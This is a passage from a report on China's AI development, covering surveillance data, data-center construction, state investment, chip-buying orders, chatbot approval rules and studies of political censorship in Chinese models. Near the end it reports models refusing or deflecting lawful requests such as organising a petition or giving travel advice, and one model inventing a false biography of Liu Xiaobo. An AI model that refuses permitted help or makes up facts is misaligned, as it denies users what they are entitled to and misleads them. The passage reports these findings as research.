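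These patterns fit the idea that China's police gave its companies a large home market in which to develop products they could later sell abroad. Factors other than better technology could also explain them. Beraja and colleagues also credit government subsidies, and Chinese companies may win customers through low prices. American companies may be less willing to sell to dictators or to announce such sales. But the results were similar when the researchers left out American exports, and Chinese aid to the buyers did not explain the pattern. The researchers knew the price of only about 5% of the deals. Among those, the median Chinese deal was worth $22.5 million and the median deal from other countries $21.5 million.

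The export data also raises a problem for the theory that authoritarian states have a general advantage in AI. Most autocracies buy surveillance technology rather than develop it, although their rulers fear unrest too. Police demand seems to help only where a strong software industry already exists to meet it. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* similarly argues that AI's effects on political control depend heavily on a country's existing institutions.

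### From faces to language

All the statistical evidence above concerns facial recognition, and the Chinese contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT was released. Beraja and colleagues could not tell whether growth in facial recognition drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. There appears to be no comparable study of companies that develop language models, so any argument about whether state surveillance helps them has to rest on less direct evidence.

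Camera footage is of little use to a language model, but the state also has plenty of text. There is probably not enough of it to make much difference. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. One of the Chinese state's largest collections of text is its database of court judgments, which contains more than 140 million documents. If the average judgment were 3,000 tokens long, the whole database would come to:

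140 million × 3,000 = 0.42 trillion tokens

That is about 3% of what DeepSeek used, and judgments repeat a lot of standard legal language. Chinese courts published the judgments online, so foreign developers could collect them too. Secret police files might contain more text, but reports on suspects would not teach a model much mathematics or programming.

State records are even less useful in post-training, where a model produces much of its own training data by attempting problems whose answers a computer can check. This mainly requires compute and good problems, and police forces have no special supply of either.

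Surveillance can also spoil the data it collects, as Eddie Yang's experiment with Weibo posts suggested. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that systems trained on data from a fearful population learn from evasive and manipulated signals. This is a bigger problem for systems that analyze language than for facial recognition, because people can change what they say more easily than how they look.

Chinese developers' behaviour suggests that they need data the state cannot give them. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are correct, several of them went to a lot of trouble to get answers from an American model. They would have had less reason to do so if government records were a good substitute.

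Government contracts may also give chatbot developers less data than they gave facial recognition companies. When Z.ai installs a model on a customer's own computers, the customer's documents can stay there, and Z.ai may not see users' questions or the model's replies. A company that runs a popular chatbot on its own servers can see both, so a developer that wants feedback may learn more from ordinary users than from the police.

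Russia is a rough comparison. Its police use facial recognition against protesters, and one of its companies was among the world's best at the technology, yet Russia has no frontier language model. War and sanctions may explain much of that, but Russia's experience gives no reason to expect success in facial recognition to carry over to language models.

### What became of the facial-recognition companies

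Police work does not seem to have given companies an advantage in AI that carried over to language models. SenseTime and Megvii, the best-known facial recognition companies, are not among the leading Chinese developers today. Of today's leaders, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not start out in surveillance, and Alibaba and ByteDance make most of their money from shopping and advertising.

Working for the police also hurt some companies. In October 2019 the US government restricted exports of American technology to SenseTime, Megvii and several other companies because of their role in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Megvii had applied that year to list its shares in Hong Kong. The application lapsed, and in 2024 Megvii withdrew a later application to list in Shanghai.

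Demand from Chinese cities was also unreliable. SenseTime's revenue from "smart city" products, which include systems for policing and traffic, fell by about half in 2022, to 1.1 billion yuan. The company has since moved most of its business to generative AI. The figures in the first row of the table below come from Caixin Global's *Tech Brief Aug 29* (2025), those in the second from KrASIA's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth*, and those in the third from The Standard's *China's SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing*.

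| SenseTime's revenue, in billions of yuan | Total | Generative AI | Computer vision | Computer vision's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.44 | 18% |
| All of 2025 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 22% |
| First half of 2026 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.50 | 17% |

SenseTime's revenue from computer vision, the field that includes facial recognition, fell by 14.8% in the first half of 2025 but grew by 13.9% in the first half of 2026. Computer vision is now a small part of the company. The figures combine police customers with shops, banks and factories, so police work must be an even smaller part.

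SenseTime is still struggling to make money. It reported a profit of 617 million yuan for the first half of 2026, its first since listing its shares in 2021. But The Standard attributes this partly to a rise in the value of its investments in other AI companies. By SenseTime's own adjusted measure, it lost 386 million yuan.

SenseTime's growth has picked up since. SenseTime (2026) reported revenue of 3.79 billion yuan for the first nine months of the year, up 30.4%, and said its generative AI revenue had more than doubled in the third quarter. The nine-month figure is equivalent to roughly $730 million a year. By September, MiniMax, founded in 2021, was earning revenue at a slightly higher annual rate, and Z.ai at more than twice SenseTime's rate. The nine-month average understates SenseTime's current sales because the company is growing, but its years of police work have not put it ahead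 of newer rivals.

Some of SenseTime's experience may have carried over to generating images. The company says that its U1 Pro model ranked behind only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 series on DesignArena, a leaderboard for AI-generated designs. Engineers who have spent a decade teaching computers to interpret pictures probably have an advantage in teaching them to draw. That advantage would come from their skill rather than from police footage, which mostly shows streets from fixed positions. ByteDance has far more varied video from Douyin, whose users made it voluntarily.

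The best argument for a lasting benefit is that police contracts helped pay for an industry in which Chinese engineers learned to train large neural networks. Some of those engineers later built language models. Yan Junjie, for example, was a vice president of SenseTime before he founded MiniMax. Nobody has measured how much this contributed. Other employers also trained such engineers, including Microsoft, whose research laboratory in Beijing produced many of China's leading AI specialists.

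### Other records that states hold

Governments have data besides surveillance video that could matter more in future. Beraja and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to health records, which help AI diagnose disease, and to satellite data, which is useful in transport and mining. In these fields too, the state often has information that no company could easily collect itself.

Access to health data depends less on authoritarian rule than access to police video does. Beraja and colleagues themselves cite Britain's National Health Service, which signed a contract with Amazon for AI medical services. Taiwan, another democracy, has health insurance records covering nearly its whole population. An authoritarian government can ignore patients who object, but it still has to get its own agencies to share their data, and Karpa and colleagues found that Chinese local governments were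 reluctant to do so.

Robots may offer a better opportunity, because the internet contains very little data on how to handle objects. Chinese local governments have helped to pay for centers where people guide humanoid robots through tasks, such as folding clothes, and record the movements. If these recordings prove valuable, China will have gained an advantage from public spending on data collected with consent. An elected government could pay for the same centers.

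## Does state direction build data centers faster and spend money better?

China has far more electricity than the United States and builds data centers somewhat faster. So far these advantages have given it little additional compute, because it lacks the chips to fill the data centers it already has. Its record in choosing where to build and which companies to fund is mixed.

### Building times in Ulanqab

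Most of the evidence that China builds data centers quickly comes from Ulanqab, a city of fewer than 2 million people in Inner Mongolia that used to depend mainly on farming. By late October 2026, developers had signed up for 109 computing projects there, according to Global Times' *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes*.

The most quoted comparison is that a data center takes 12 to 18 months to build in Ulanqab and 18 to 24 months in the United States. It comes from a 2026 Financial Times report by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan published in Arabic. Other outlets have repeated it without adding evidence, including Világgazdaság in its Hungarian article *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*. The comparison also compares expected build times at one of China's best sites with typical ones across the United States.

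CNN sent reporters to the city. Most of its Bayin industrial park took shape in two years, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's account of their story. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* cites the Financial Times for a claim that Chinese data centers cost about a fifth as much to build as American ones. This is probably a garbled version of a Goldman Sachs estimate, reported by Olcott and Wu, that building in Ulanqab costs about 20% less than in big Chinese cities.

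Epoch AI independently tracked construction at a campus in Ulanqab, owned by the data center company VNET, using satellite images. Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings in late March 2024. Allowing three months to install equipment, Epoch AI estimates that one was running by July 2025 and the other by November, about 15 and 19 months later. Builders cleared land for a second group of buildings in late 2024 but had not finished the structures by mid-2026, so these will probably take about two years. These times overlap with the American range.

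American companies can also build quickly. Elon Musk's xAI says it installed 100,000 chips in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. It did this partly by running gas turbines on the site instead of waiting for grid power.

Suppose Chinese developers really do save six months, the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's total recently did, finishing everything six months sooner would multiply the compute available at any moment by:

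2.6^(6 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.6

That would be a useful gain, but the American lead is seven- to fourteenfold. China would also benefit only if the chips were ready when the buildings were.

### Opposition in the two countries

Neither CNN nor CBS found any public opposition to data centers in China. Henry Wang, who heads a think tank in Beijing, told CBS that such opposition was "never heard of". CBS also cites a United Nations survey in which as many as 80% of Chinese people supported building them. The Chinese government generally does not tolerate protests, and it controls what the media report about data centers, so the lack of visible opposition is weak evidence that everyone approves.

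Some local people have gained. As many as 30,000 workers have come to Ulanqab, and shopkeepers there told reporters business was much better. A farmer received more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) for giving up 0.7 hectares, more than half his land, according to UA.News' *Ulanqab in China signs 109 computing center projects*.

Water is the most likely source of complaints. Ulanqab often has droughts, and its data centers used 1.54 million cubic metres of water in 2025. That was only 0.33% of the city's consumption, but the number of data centers is growing fast. A commentary outlet linked to the region's official press warned that the pressure on water "must not be ignored", according to a report from Inner Mongolia in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Officials evidently allow some discussion of the problem, but residents have no way to stop a project that officials want.

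On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Democrats, who will control Congress from January, are preparing tougher rules on AI and data centers, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*.

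The two political systems do differ here, but the United States has kept its lead so far. The American share of the world's new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, while opposition was already growing. The votes will mostly affect data centers that would have opened in 2027 or later. Developers can move some of these abroad or to states with less opposition, though moving takes time and money.

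### Where China's spare electricity comes from

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times. It plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has in total. Goldman Sachs predicts that China will have about 400 gigawatts to spare in 2030, roughly three times what the world's data centers will need, as Mint's *China's AI power play* reports.

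American developers often have to wait for power. The International Energy Agency estimates that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in an advanced economy, and that waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. In late 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers could be 44 gigawatts short of the power they need within three years. OpenAI calls the difference in power supply between the two countries an "electron gap".

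China built its grid to prepare for more factories, electric cars and electrically heated buildings, and to import less fuel, not for AI. The Straits Times credits the grid to Beijing's ability to keep to its plans for years, and contrasts this with the United States, where control of the government changes hands.

Elected governments have also built power systems quickly. France ordered most of its nuclear reactors in about a decade after the 1973 oil crisis. American electricity generation more than quadrupled between 1950 and 1970. It barely grew from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s because demand was flat, so utilities had little reason to build. Much of today's American power shortage therefore exists because demand rose suddenly after years of stagnation, which could have happened under any government.

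Authoritarian rule probably makes it easier to build transmission lines and dams, which affect many landowners. An American line may need the consent of several states, any of which can delay it. But these delays are partly a result of federalism, and a democracy with a stronger central government would have fewer of them.

The surplus is also partly a mistake, because planners put much of the power far from customers. Wind and solar farms in the west produced more than local customers could use. Two research groups cited by CNN estimate that China wasted enough renewable electricity in the first half of 2026 to supply Mexico for a year. Meanwhile, The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) reports, citing BloombergNEF research, that some other parts of China are short of grid connections, which take longer to build than the data centers themselves. Data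 centers that can be built near the power now make the planners' mistake less harmful.

### What spare power is worth without chips

Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study, describe energy as the main limit on new AI data centers outside China. Inside China the main limit is chips. VNET's campus gives a sense of how far China is from running out of power. Epoch AI estimates that its chips, probably Huawei's Ascend 910C, draw 221 megawatts and provide 123,000 H100e, which is about 1.8 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need:

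880,000 H100e × 1.8 kilowatts ≈ 1.6 gigawatts

The newer Ascend 950 may need more power per H100e, and cooling would add to the total. Even twice as much power would be small compared with the 24 gigawatts that Chinese data centers already have, according to SemiAnalysis figures in the Financial Times. Developers are building or have announced another 50 gigawatts.

American data centers have 56 gigawatts of power capacity, 2.3 times as much as China's, yet the United States has at least seven times as much AI compute. Many Chinese data centers run ordinary software rather than AI, and Chinese AI chips do less work per watt. Power capacity is therefore a poor guide to a country's position in AI.

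The opening of Envision's Galaxy Campus in Ulanqab in August 2026 shows how planned capacity can be mistaken for existing capacity. Global Times reported that the campus supported a million AI chips, and a caption called it the world's largest single AI computing facility. But nearly three months later, local authorities put the whole city's computing capacity at 190,000 petaflops (millions of billions of operations per second). At 16-bit precision that is about 190,000 H100e, far less than a million modern chips would provide. Envision's figure of a million is the number of chips the site could hold. Developers in the city had built 720,000 server racks and were operating 460,000 of them.

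Cheap electricity also matters less to the cost of AI than one might expect. Data centers in Ulanqab pay about 0.358 yuan (5 cents) per kilowatt-hour, compared with about 0.80 yuan in Beijing. If VNET's chips ran at full power all year, the lower price would save:

221,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.442 yuan ≈ 856 million yuan, or about $127 million

Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the campus at $8.4 billion, most of it for chips. Spread over five years, that is $1.7 billion a year, and the annual saving on electricity is less than 8% of that.

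China's spare power would become much more valuable if the country obtained many more chips while American developers were still waiting for power from the grid. American companies can partly ease their power shortage by building in other countries that have power available. Chinese companies could similarly ease their chip shortage by renting chips abroad, but the US rule of November 2026 has made that much harder.

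Officials and outside analysts disagree about how soon China will use its surplus. Chinese data centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, or 1.6% of the country's electricity. The head of the National Energy Administration expects about 800 billion by 2030, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*, while BloombergNEF forecasts 329 billion. To reach the official figure, consumption would have to grow nearly fivefold in five years, which seems unlikely without many more chips.

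### East Data, West Computing

The Chinese government's main program for deciding where to build data centers is called "East Data, West Computing". Officials unveiled it in 2021 and launched it in 2022. It designates eight regions as national computing hubs, several of them in the west, and ten clusters of data centers within them. Data centers near the eastern cities are meant to handle tasks that need an instant response, such as guiding driverless cars, while those in the west store data and train models, since a short delay does not harm that work.

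The program has shifted construction toward the north and northwest, where BloombergNEF found more than half of China's planned data centers. Developers in the hubs get better network access but must meet efficiency and utilization targets, and new data centers must get over 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. The government had supplied 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) of the more than 200 billion yuan invested in the hubs by mid-2024, according to Asia Financial's *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech*.

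Local governments added their own subsidies. Hunan province covers 10% of the cost of equipment and software for large computing centers, up to 20 million yuan. Wuhu, an eastern city, sets aside 100 million yuan a year for computing vouchers, and local subsidies there cover up to 30% of the price of AI chips. These incentives attracted investors who had plenty of money but knew little about the business. In 2025 the Financial Times reported "blind investment" since 2022 in remote provinces that lacked both customers and technicians.

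### How much of the capacity is idle

In 2026 a manager at Tencent's cloud business, Zhang Jin, estimated that chips in Chinese computing centers were on average less than 30% used. Huxiu's *中国智算中心GPU利用率不足30%* (2026), a Chinese business article, concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted. But Zhang's figure combines two different problems. He multiplied how fast the chips ran compared with their rating by how fully they were occupied:

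0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3

Only the second number concerns idle chips. No data center achieves its full rated speed, and Meta reported using about 40% of its chips' rated speed when it trained its Llama 3 model in 2024. Tencent sells cloud services, so it has a reason to describe other companies' data centers as inefficient.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, measured idleness more directly and found that customers used 1.4 billion of the roughly 3.8 billion chip-hours that computing centers offered in 2025, or 36.8%. This figure probably overstates the waste, because it seems to leave out most of the chips that large companies run for themselves, which are likely to be busier. It would take 434,000 chips to provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei alone shipped 1.3 million AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

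The 2.4 billion unused hours are equivalent to about 274,000 chips sitting idle all year. If all were 910Cs, they would amount to 208,000 H100e, or about 12% of the 1.8 million that Epoch AI's figures for owned and smuggled chips imply China has. Many are probably older, weaker chips. Using them all would help, but would close very little of the gap with the United States.

At the same time, Chinese companies face a shortage of compute. The computing company Paratera told Chinese journalists that it used 90% to 95% of its capacity, and Huxiu reports that leading companies have orders until 2028. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the idle capacity to incompatible software, poor scheduling and weak coordination between suppliers and customers. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, said at a conference that training needs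 large clusters while inference needs small groups of chips, and that places with cheap power lack customers (*China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Yicai Global, 2026). A remote city with a few hundred old chips therefore cannot offer what DeepSeek needs.

Some of this comes from rewarding officials for what they build. A mayor can point to a new computing center immediately, but it may become obvious that the center is poorly used only after the mayor has moved to another post. Private investors also overbuild, and some people fear that American companies are doing so now, but investors have more reason to notice because they lose their own money.

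Beijing has tried to correct the problem. In October 2025 its main planning agency told provinces not to build large data centers outside the hubs. Large projects now need national approval before construction begins. The central government can stop local governments' waste this way, but its power to block projects also slows construction. Demand may also absorb some of the excess. Edison Lee, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told the Financial Times that he saw no risk of overbuilding because use of AI was growing so fast.

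### The state as an investor

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the best study of how the Chinese state chooses AI companies. It examines guidance funds, which take shares in companies as private venture capitalists do. Most of the money passes through other funds first, so the researchers traced it through up to four layers of shareholdings to companies that make or sell something.

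Researchers found 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023. The funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies, which was 23% of their total investment. AI made up 21% of private funds' portfolios, so the state did not favor AI much more than private investors did. The $184 billion also depends on a broad definition of AI, because the researchers identified AI companies by searching business registrations for words that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Many companies that have little to do with today's AI also use these words.

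In the study, private funds chose companies that had already produced about three times as much software as those the government chose. After the investment, the government-funded companies increased their software output faster, by about 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately funded companies still had the larger total output. Growth looks faster from a low base. A company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500%, while one that goes from three to fifteen has grown by 400% and produced more than twice as much.

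Companies backed by government funds registered substantially more software products than companies without any funding, even after adjusting for earlier differences. This suggests that officials don't simply give money to friends or failing firms. However, the funds may have picked companies that would have grown anyway, and the number of registered software products is a rough measure of innovation.

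Government money also seemed to attract private money. Among companies that received both, the government invested first in 71% of cases. Private funds were much more likely to follow when officials had chosen the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. Beraja and colleagues suggest that private investors learn from direct investments which companies fit the government's plans. If so, the funds partly solve a problem that the political system creates, because investors would have less need for this information if policy were more predictable.

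The funds also reach poorer inland provinces, where private investors are scarce. This may help talented people who cannot easily move to Beijing or Shanghai, but it may also spread money over places unlikely to produce a leading AI company. The study does not compare the return with the cost, and Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* says it "remains unclear" whether the results justify such large investments.

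The worst known failures were in chips. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* describes widespread corruption and waste in the state semiconductor funds, though it argues that China has since changed its approach. In 2022 party investigators opened a case against Ding Wenwu, the head of the largest of these funds. A chip factory project in Wuhan, planned to cost about 128 billion yuan, had collapsed by 2021 without producing any chips for sale. But Ding's fund also invested in SMIC and CXMT, without which China would have hardly any domestic AI chips or memory today. Private investors might not have waited so long for these companies to catch up.

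Democracies can also run government venture capital programs. Israel started a well-known one, Yozma, in 1993. China differs mainly in the scale of its funds and in how much a sign of official approval is worth.

### Totals in both countries

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private investment in AI companies in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a 23-fold difference. It notes that the Chinese figure excludes government guidance funds. If those funds had invested all their $184 billion over ten years, they would have added about $18 billion a year, which would reduce the 2025 difference to about ninefold.

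Spending by large technology companies is a better guide to compute, because they buy most of the chips. Two forecasts for 2026 are fairly close, one from Moody's, as reported in Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms' AI spending to trail US peers* (2026), and one from Rhodium Group, as cited by CNN.

| Spending in billions of dollars | China | United States | American multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
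| Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | 12.4 | 285.9 | 23 |
| The same, with an allowance for guidance funds | About 31 | 285.9 | 9 |
| Large technology companies, 2026 (Moody's) | 140 to 165 | Over 785 | About 5 to 6 |
| Listed technology companies, 2026 (Rhodium) | 139 | 800 | Nearly 6 |

Kuehn and Chawla's *Behind the Billions* reports that Amazon alone plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. That is more than Moody's expects all the leading Chinese companies to spend together. But Chinese spending is growing quickly. Figures in The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand* show that Tencent spent 166 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025.

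State funding does not close the spending gap between China and the United States. Chinese AI data centers received over $100 billion in state funding between 2021 and late 2025, according to a Reuters review of government tenders cited in Asia Financial's *China Blocks Use of Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centres*. That is roughly $20 billion to $25 billion a year. Even if all of that annual funding were added to Rhodium's figure for China, the United States would still be spending about five times as much.

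Larger totals reported for China probably include what companies such as Alibaba will spend anyway, so adding them to company spending would count that money twice. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported a five-year plan for 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) of data centers. The consultancy Trivium China (2026) pointed out that officials had given the same number in January 2025 as a projection of total investment. Trivium China called the amount, roughly $60 billion a year, "peanuts" beside American spending. China's planning agency has since cited an estimate of 4 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030.

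The Caixin Global commentary *America risks an AI bubble while China risks falling behind* (2026) argues that American investors are ignoring ordinary calculations of cost and benefit, but also that China invests too little. Much of AI's value goes to its users rather than its developers, so private companies have less reason to invest than the country as a whole does. This is an argument for public spending in any country. The commentary's claim that China invests too little also suggests that China's supposed power to concentrate resources has not yet produced enough investment.

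### Orders to buy Chinese chips

China's government controls companies most directly when it tells them which chips to buy. In late 2025 regulators ordered data centers with state funding to use only domestic chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them. At least one private developer in the northwest had to suspend a project that was going to use Nvidia chips.

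In January 2026 officials also told technology companies to pause orders of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. They later allowed small purchases. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In January the two companies and Alibaba had approval to buy more than 400,000 in total, but the planning agency must also consent to every order.

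An H200 has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H100, so 400,000 of them would provide 400,000 H100e, almost half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Officials wanted the companies to keep most of their H200s in Hong Kong, which has hardly any room for them. One company's allowance of 100,000 would need 125 megawatts, and all of Hong Kong's data centers together have about 581. Inner Mongolia has enough power for the chips, but they were not supposed to go there.

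The government also uses some of China's cheap power to offset the cost of its chip policy, by subsidizing electricity for companies that use the weaker domestic chips. After several companies complained that chips from Huawei and Cambricon used too much electricity, energy-rich provinces offered power discounts to data centers that used them. Some of these incentives could cover about a year's running costs, according to the Russian site Mail.ru's summary of a November 2025 Financial Times report.

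Beijing hopes to become independent of American suppliers. In May 2026 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said domestic hardware and software must go from "usable" to "easy to use", according to Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). Guaranteed customers provide Chinese chipmakers with income to invest and expose faults in the software. The US rule of November 2026 has strengthened the case for independence, because Washington can now cut off companies that relied on renting Nvidia chips abroad, as Beijing had feared.

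Huawei cannot make enough chips for its existing customers, and keeping the H200 out does not increase its output while factories and memory are the limit. For now, the policy mainly leaves Chinese developers with less compute. It makes more sense as a way to assure investors that Chinese chipmakers will still have customers when their new factories open. In January, officials considered a compromise that would have let companies buy H200s if they also bought a certain share of domestic chips. This would have kept much of that assurance while giving developers more compute.

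Tencent said in May 2026 that domestic supply was improving every month, according to The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending*. By December the outlook was worse. Tencent was considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes, according to *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand, and people familiar with the plans expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the American rule "sets everyone back in China."

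Democracies also favor domestic suppliers, and an elected government could require Chinese-style quotas in data centers that it pays for. But without a published rule that could be challenged in court, it would have a much harder time making private companies give up foreign chips they want and can legally buy. Reuters could not establish which Chinese agency had issued the order on state-funded data centers. The power to direct private companies this way depends on authoritarian rule, and its use has reduced the compute available to Chinese developers in 2026. That loss will have been worthwhile only if it makes Chinese chips competitive much sooner, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to be further behind Nvidia in 2028 than it is now.

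## What censorship and party control cost Chinese AI

Censorship has clearly made Chinese models worse at answering questions about Chinese politics, but there is little sign that it has made them worse at mathematics or programming. The Communist Party's treatment of entrepreneurs and researchers may have harmed China more than censorship has, but the evidence for this is weaker because most of it comes from individual cases.

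### How a chatbot gets approval

China regulates public chatbots mainly through the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, had proposed a much stricter version that April. According to a history of Chinese AI policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the draft would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. No language model can meet that standard, and the CAC softened the rules after Chinese scholars suggested changes and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly.

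The final rules still require approval before launch for any service that could influence public opinion or help people mobilise. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that the provider files its algorithm with the central CAC and the service itself with the CAC's provincial office. A company that only builds an app on someone else's approved model can register the app with the local office, according to Digital Policy Alert, a global tracker of technology rules.

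With the filing, the provider submits a safety assessment that follows a technical standard, available in English as ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The standard lists more than 30 risks. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that some of them, such as biased algorithms and copyright infringement, worry regulators everywhere, while others concern how models should answer questions about China's political system and history. Developers must also filter illegal content out of their training data in several stages, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*.

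The provider then asks the model thousands of questions on subjects that range from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. At least 90% of the answers must be "correct", according to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026). The standard also limits excessive caution, and a model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300 legitimate questions, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy.

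Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that approval takes three to six months, including reviews by provincial and national regulators. The number of approved services has grown quickly. The first three figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the fourth from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the last from Digital Policy Alert.

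| Date | Generative AI services approved so far |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
| August 2024 | 188 |
| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| February 2026 | 796 |

The CAC approved about 20 services a month in 2024 and 37 a month in 2025. These figures leave out services that failed the review and companies that never applied. Sheehan reports that in 2023 some companies waited several months for an answer, and that others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. He does not say how many, so it is unclear whether China lost only a few weak competitors or a company that could have become as successful as DeepSeek.

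The wait for regulatory approval probably explains little of the four-to-seven-month lag of Chinese models behind American ones. If every frontier model had to wait three to six months, Chinese developers would be finishing equally good models only slightly later than American ones, which is hard to believe given how much less compute they have. They also tend to release new models quickly, so regulators probably do not repeat the full review for every version.

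The standard also bars companies from building public services on foreign models not filed with the CAC, a rule that Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* called "a big deal". When the standard came out in early 2024, Meta's Llama was among the best open-weight models, so a Chinese start-up that could not use it lost a good starting point. That disadvantage has faded because the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

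Sheehan argues that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. He does not think the rules helped. He thinks capital, talent and compute matter far more than regulation, and that the CAC learned to enforce the rules more sensibly through its frequent meetings with companies. China's progress shows that its companies could bear the burden, but they might have caught up sooner without it.

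### What the models refuse to answer

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured how censorship affects models' political answers. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. The questions covered events that censors had removed from social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested.

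| Model, asked in Chinese | Year tested | Refused to answer | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 2023 | 32% | – |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10% |

Some of the inaccurate answers were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology. Censorship can also affect answers to harmless questions. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao stand nearby.

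Pan and Xu's results suggest that developers restricted political answers deliberately, and that censorship of the Chinese internet, which limits the training data on these subjects, does not fully explain the refusals. When Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English, the models refused somewhat less often than in Chinese, but the difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. On 30 less sensitive questions, Chinese and American models behaved much more alike.

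It is harder to show that the 2023 rules caused the refusals, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved it. ChatGLM, which refused least, was released before the rules took effect, but it also came out of a university, which might explain why it was more open.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. The researchers asked in English for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, such as organising a petition, and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of those set in a foreign country. Four American models were also more cautious about China, refusing 23% of the requests set there and 0% of the foreign ones. Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but would not help with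 the same petition in Chinese cities.

The Chinese models were most cautious about helping people act together. They refused 60% of requests to organise others and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They often refused to help organise even when the activity supported the government. When asked in Chinese, they refused outright less often, but 23% of their answers withheld direct help without refusing, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore understates the censorship that Chinese users encounter.

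Developers have some choice in how much their models censor. *R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek's earlier V3 model on 10,030 questions that the company's R1 model censored, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. DeepSeek released the two models within weeks of each other under the same rules, so the difference must come largely from how the company trained them.

### Whether censorship harms other abilities

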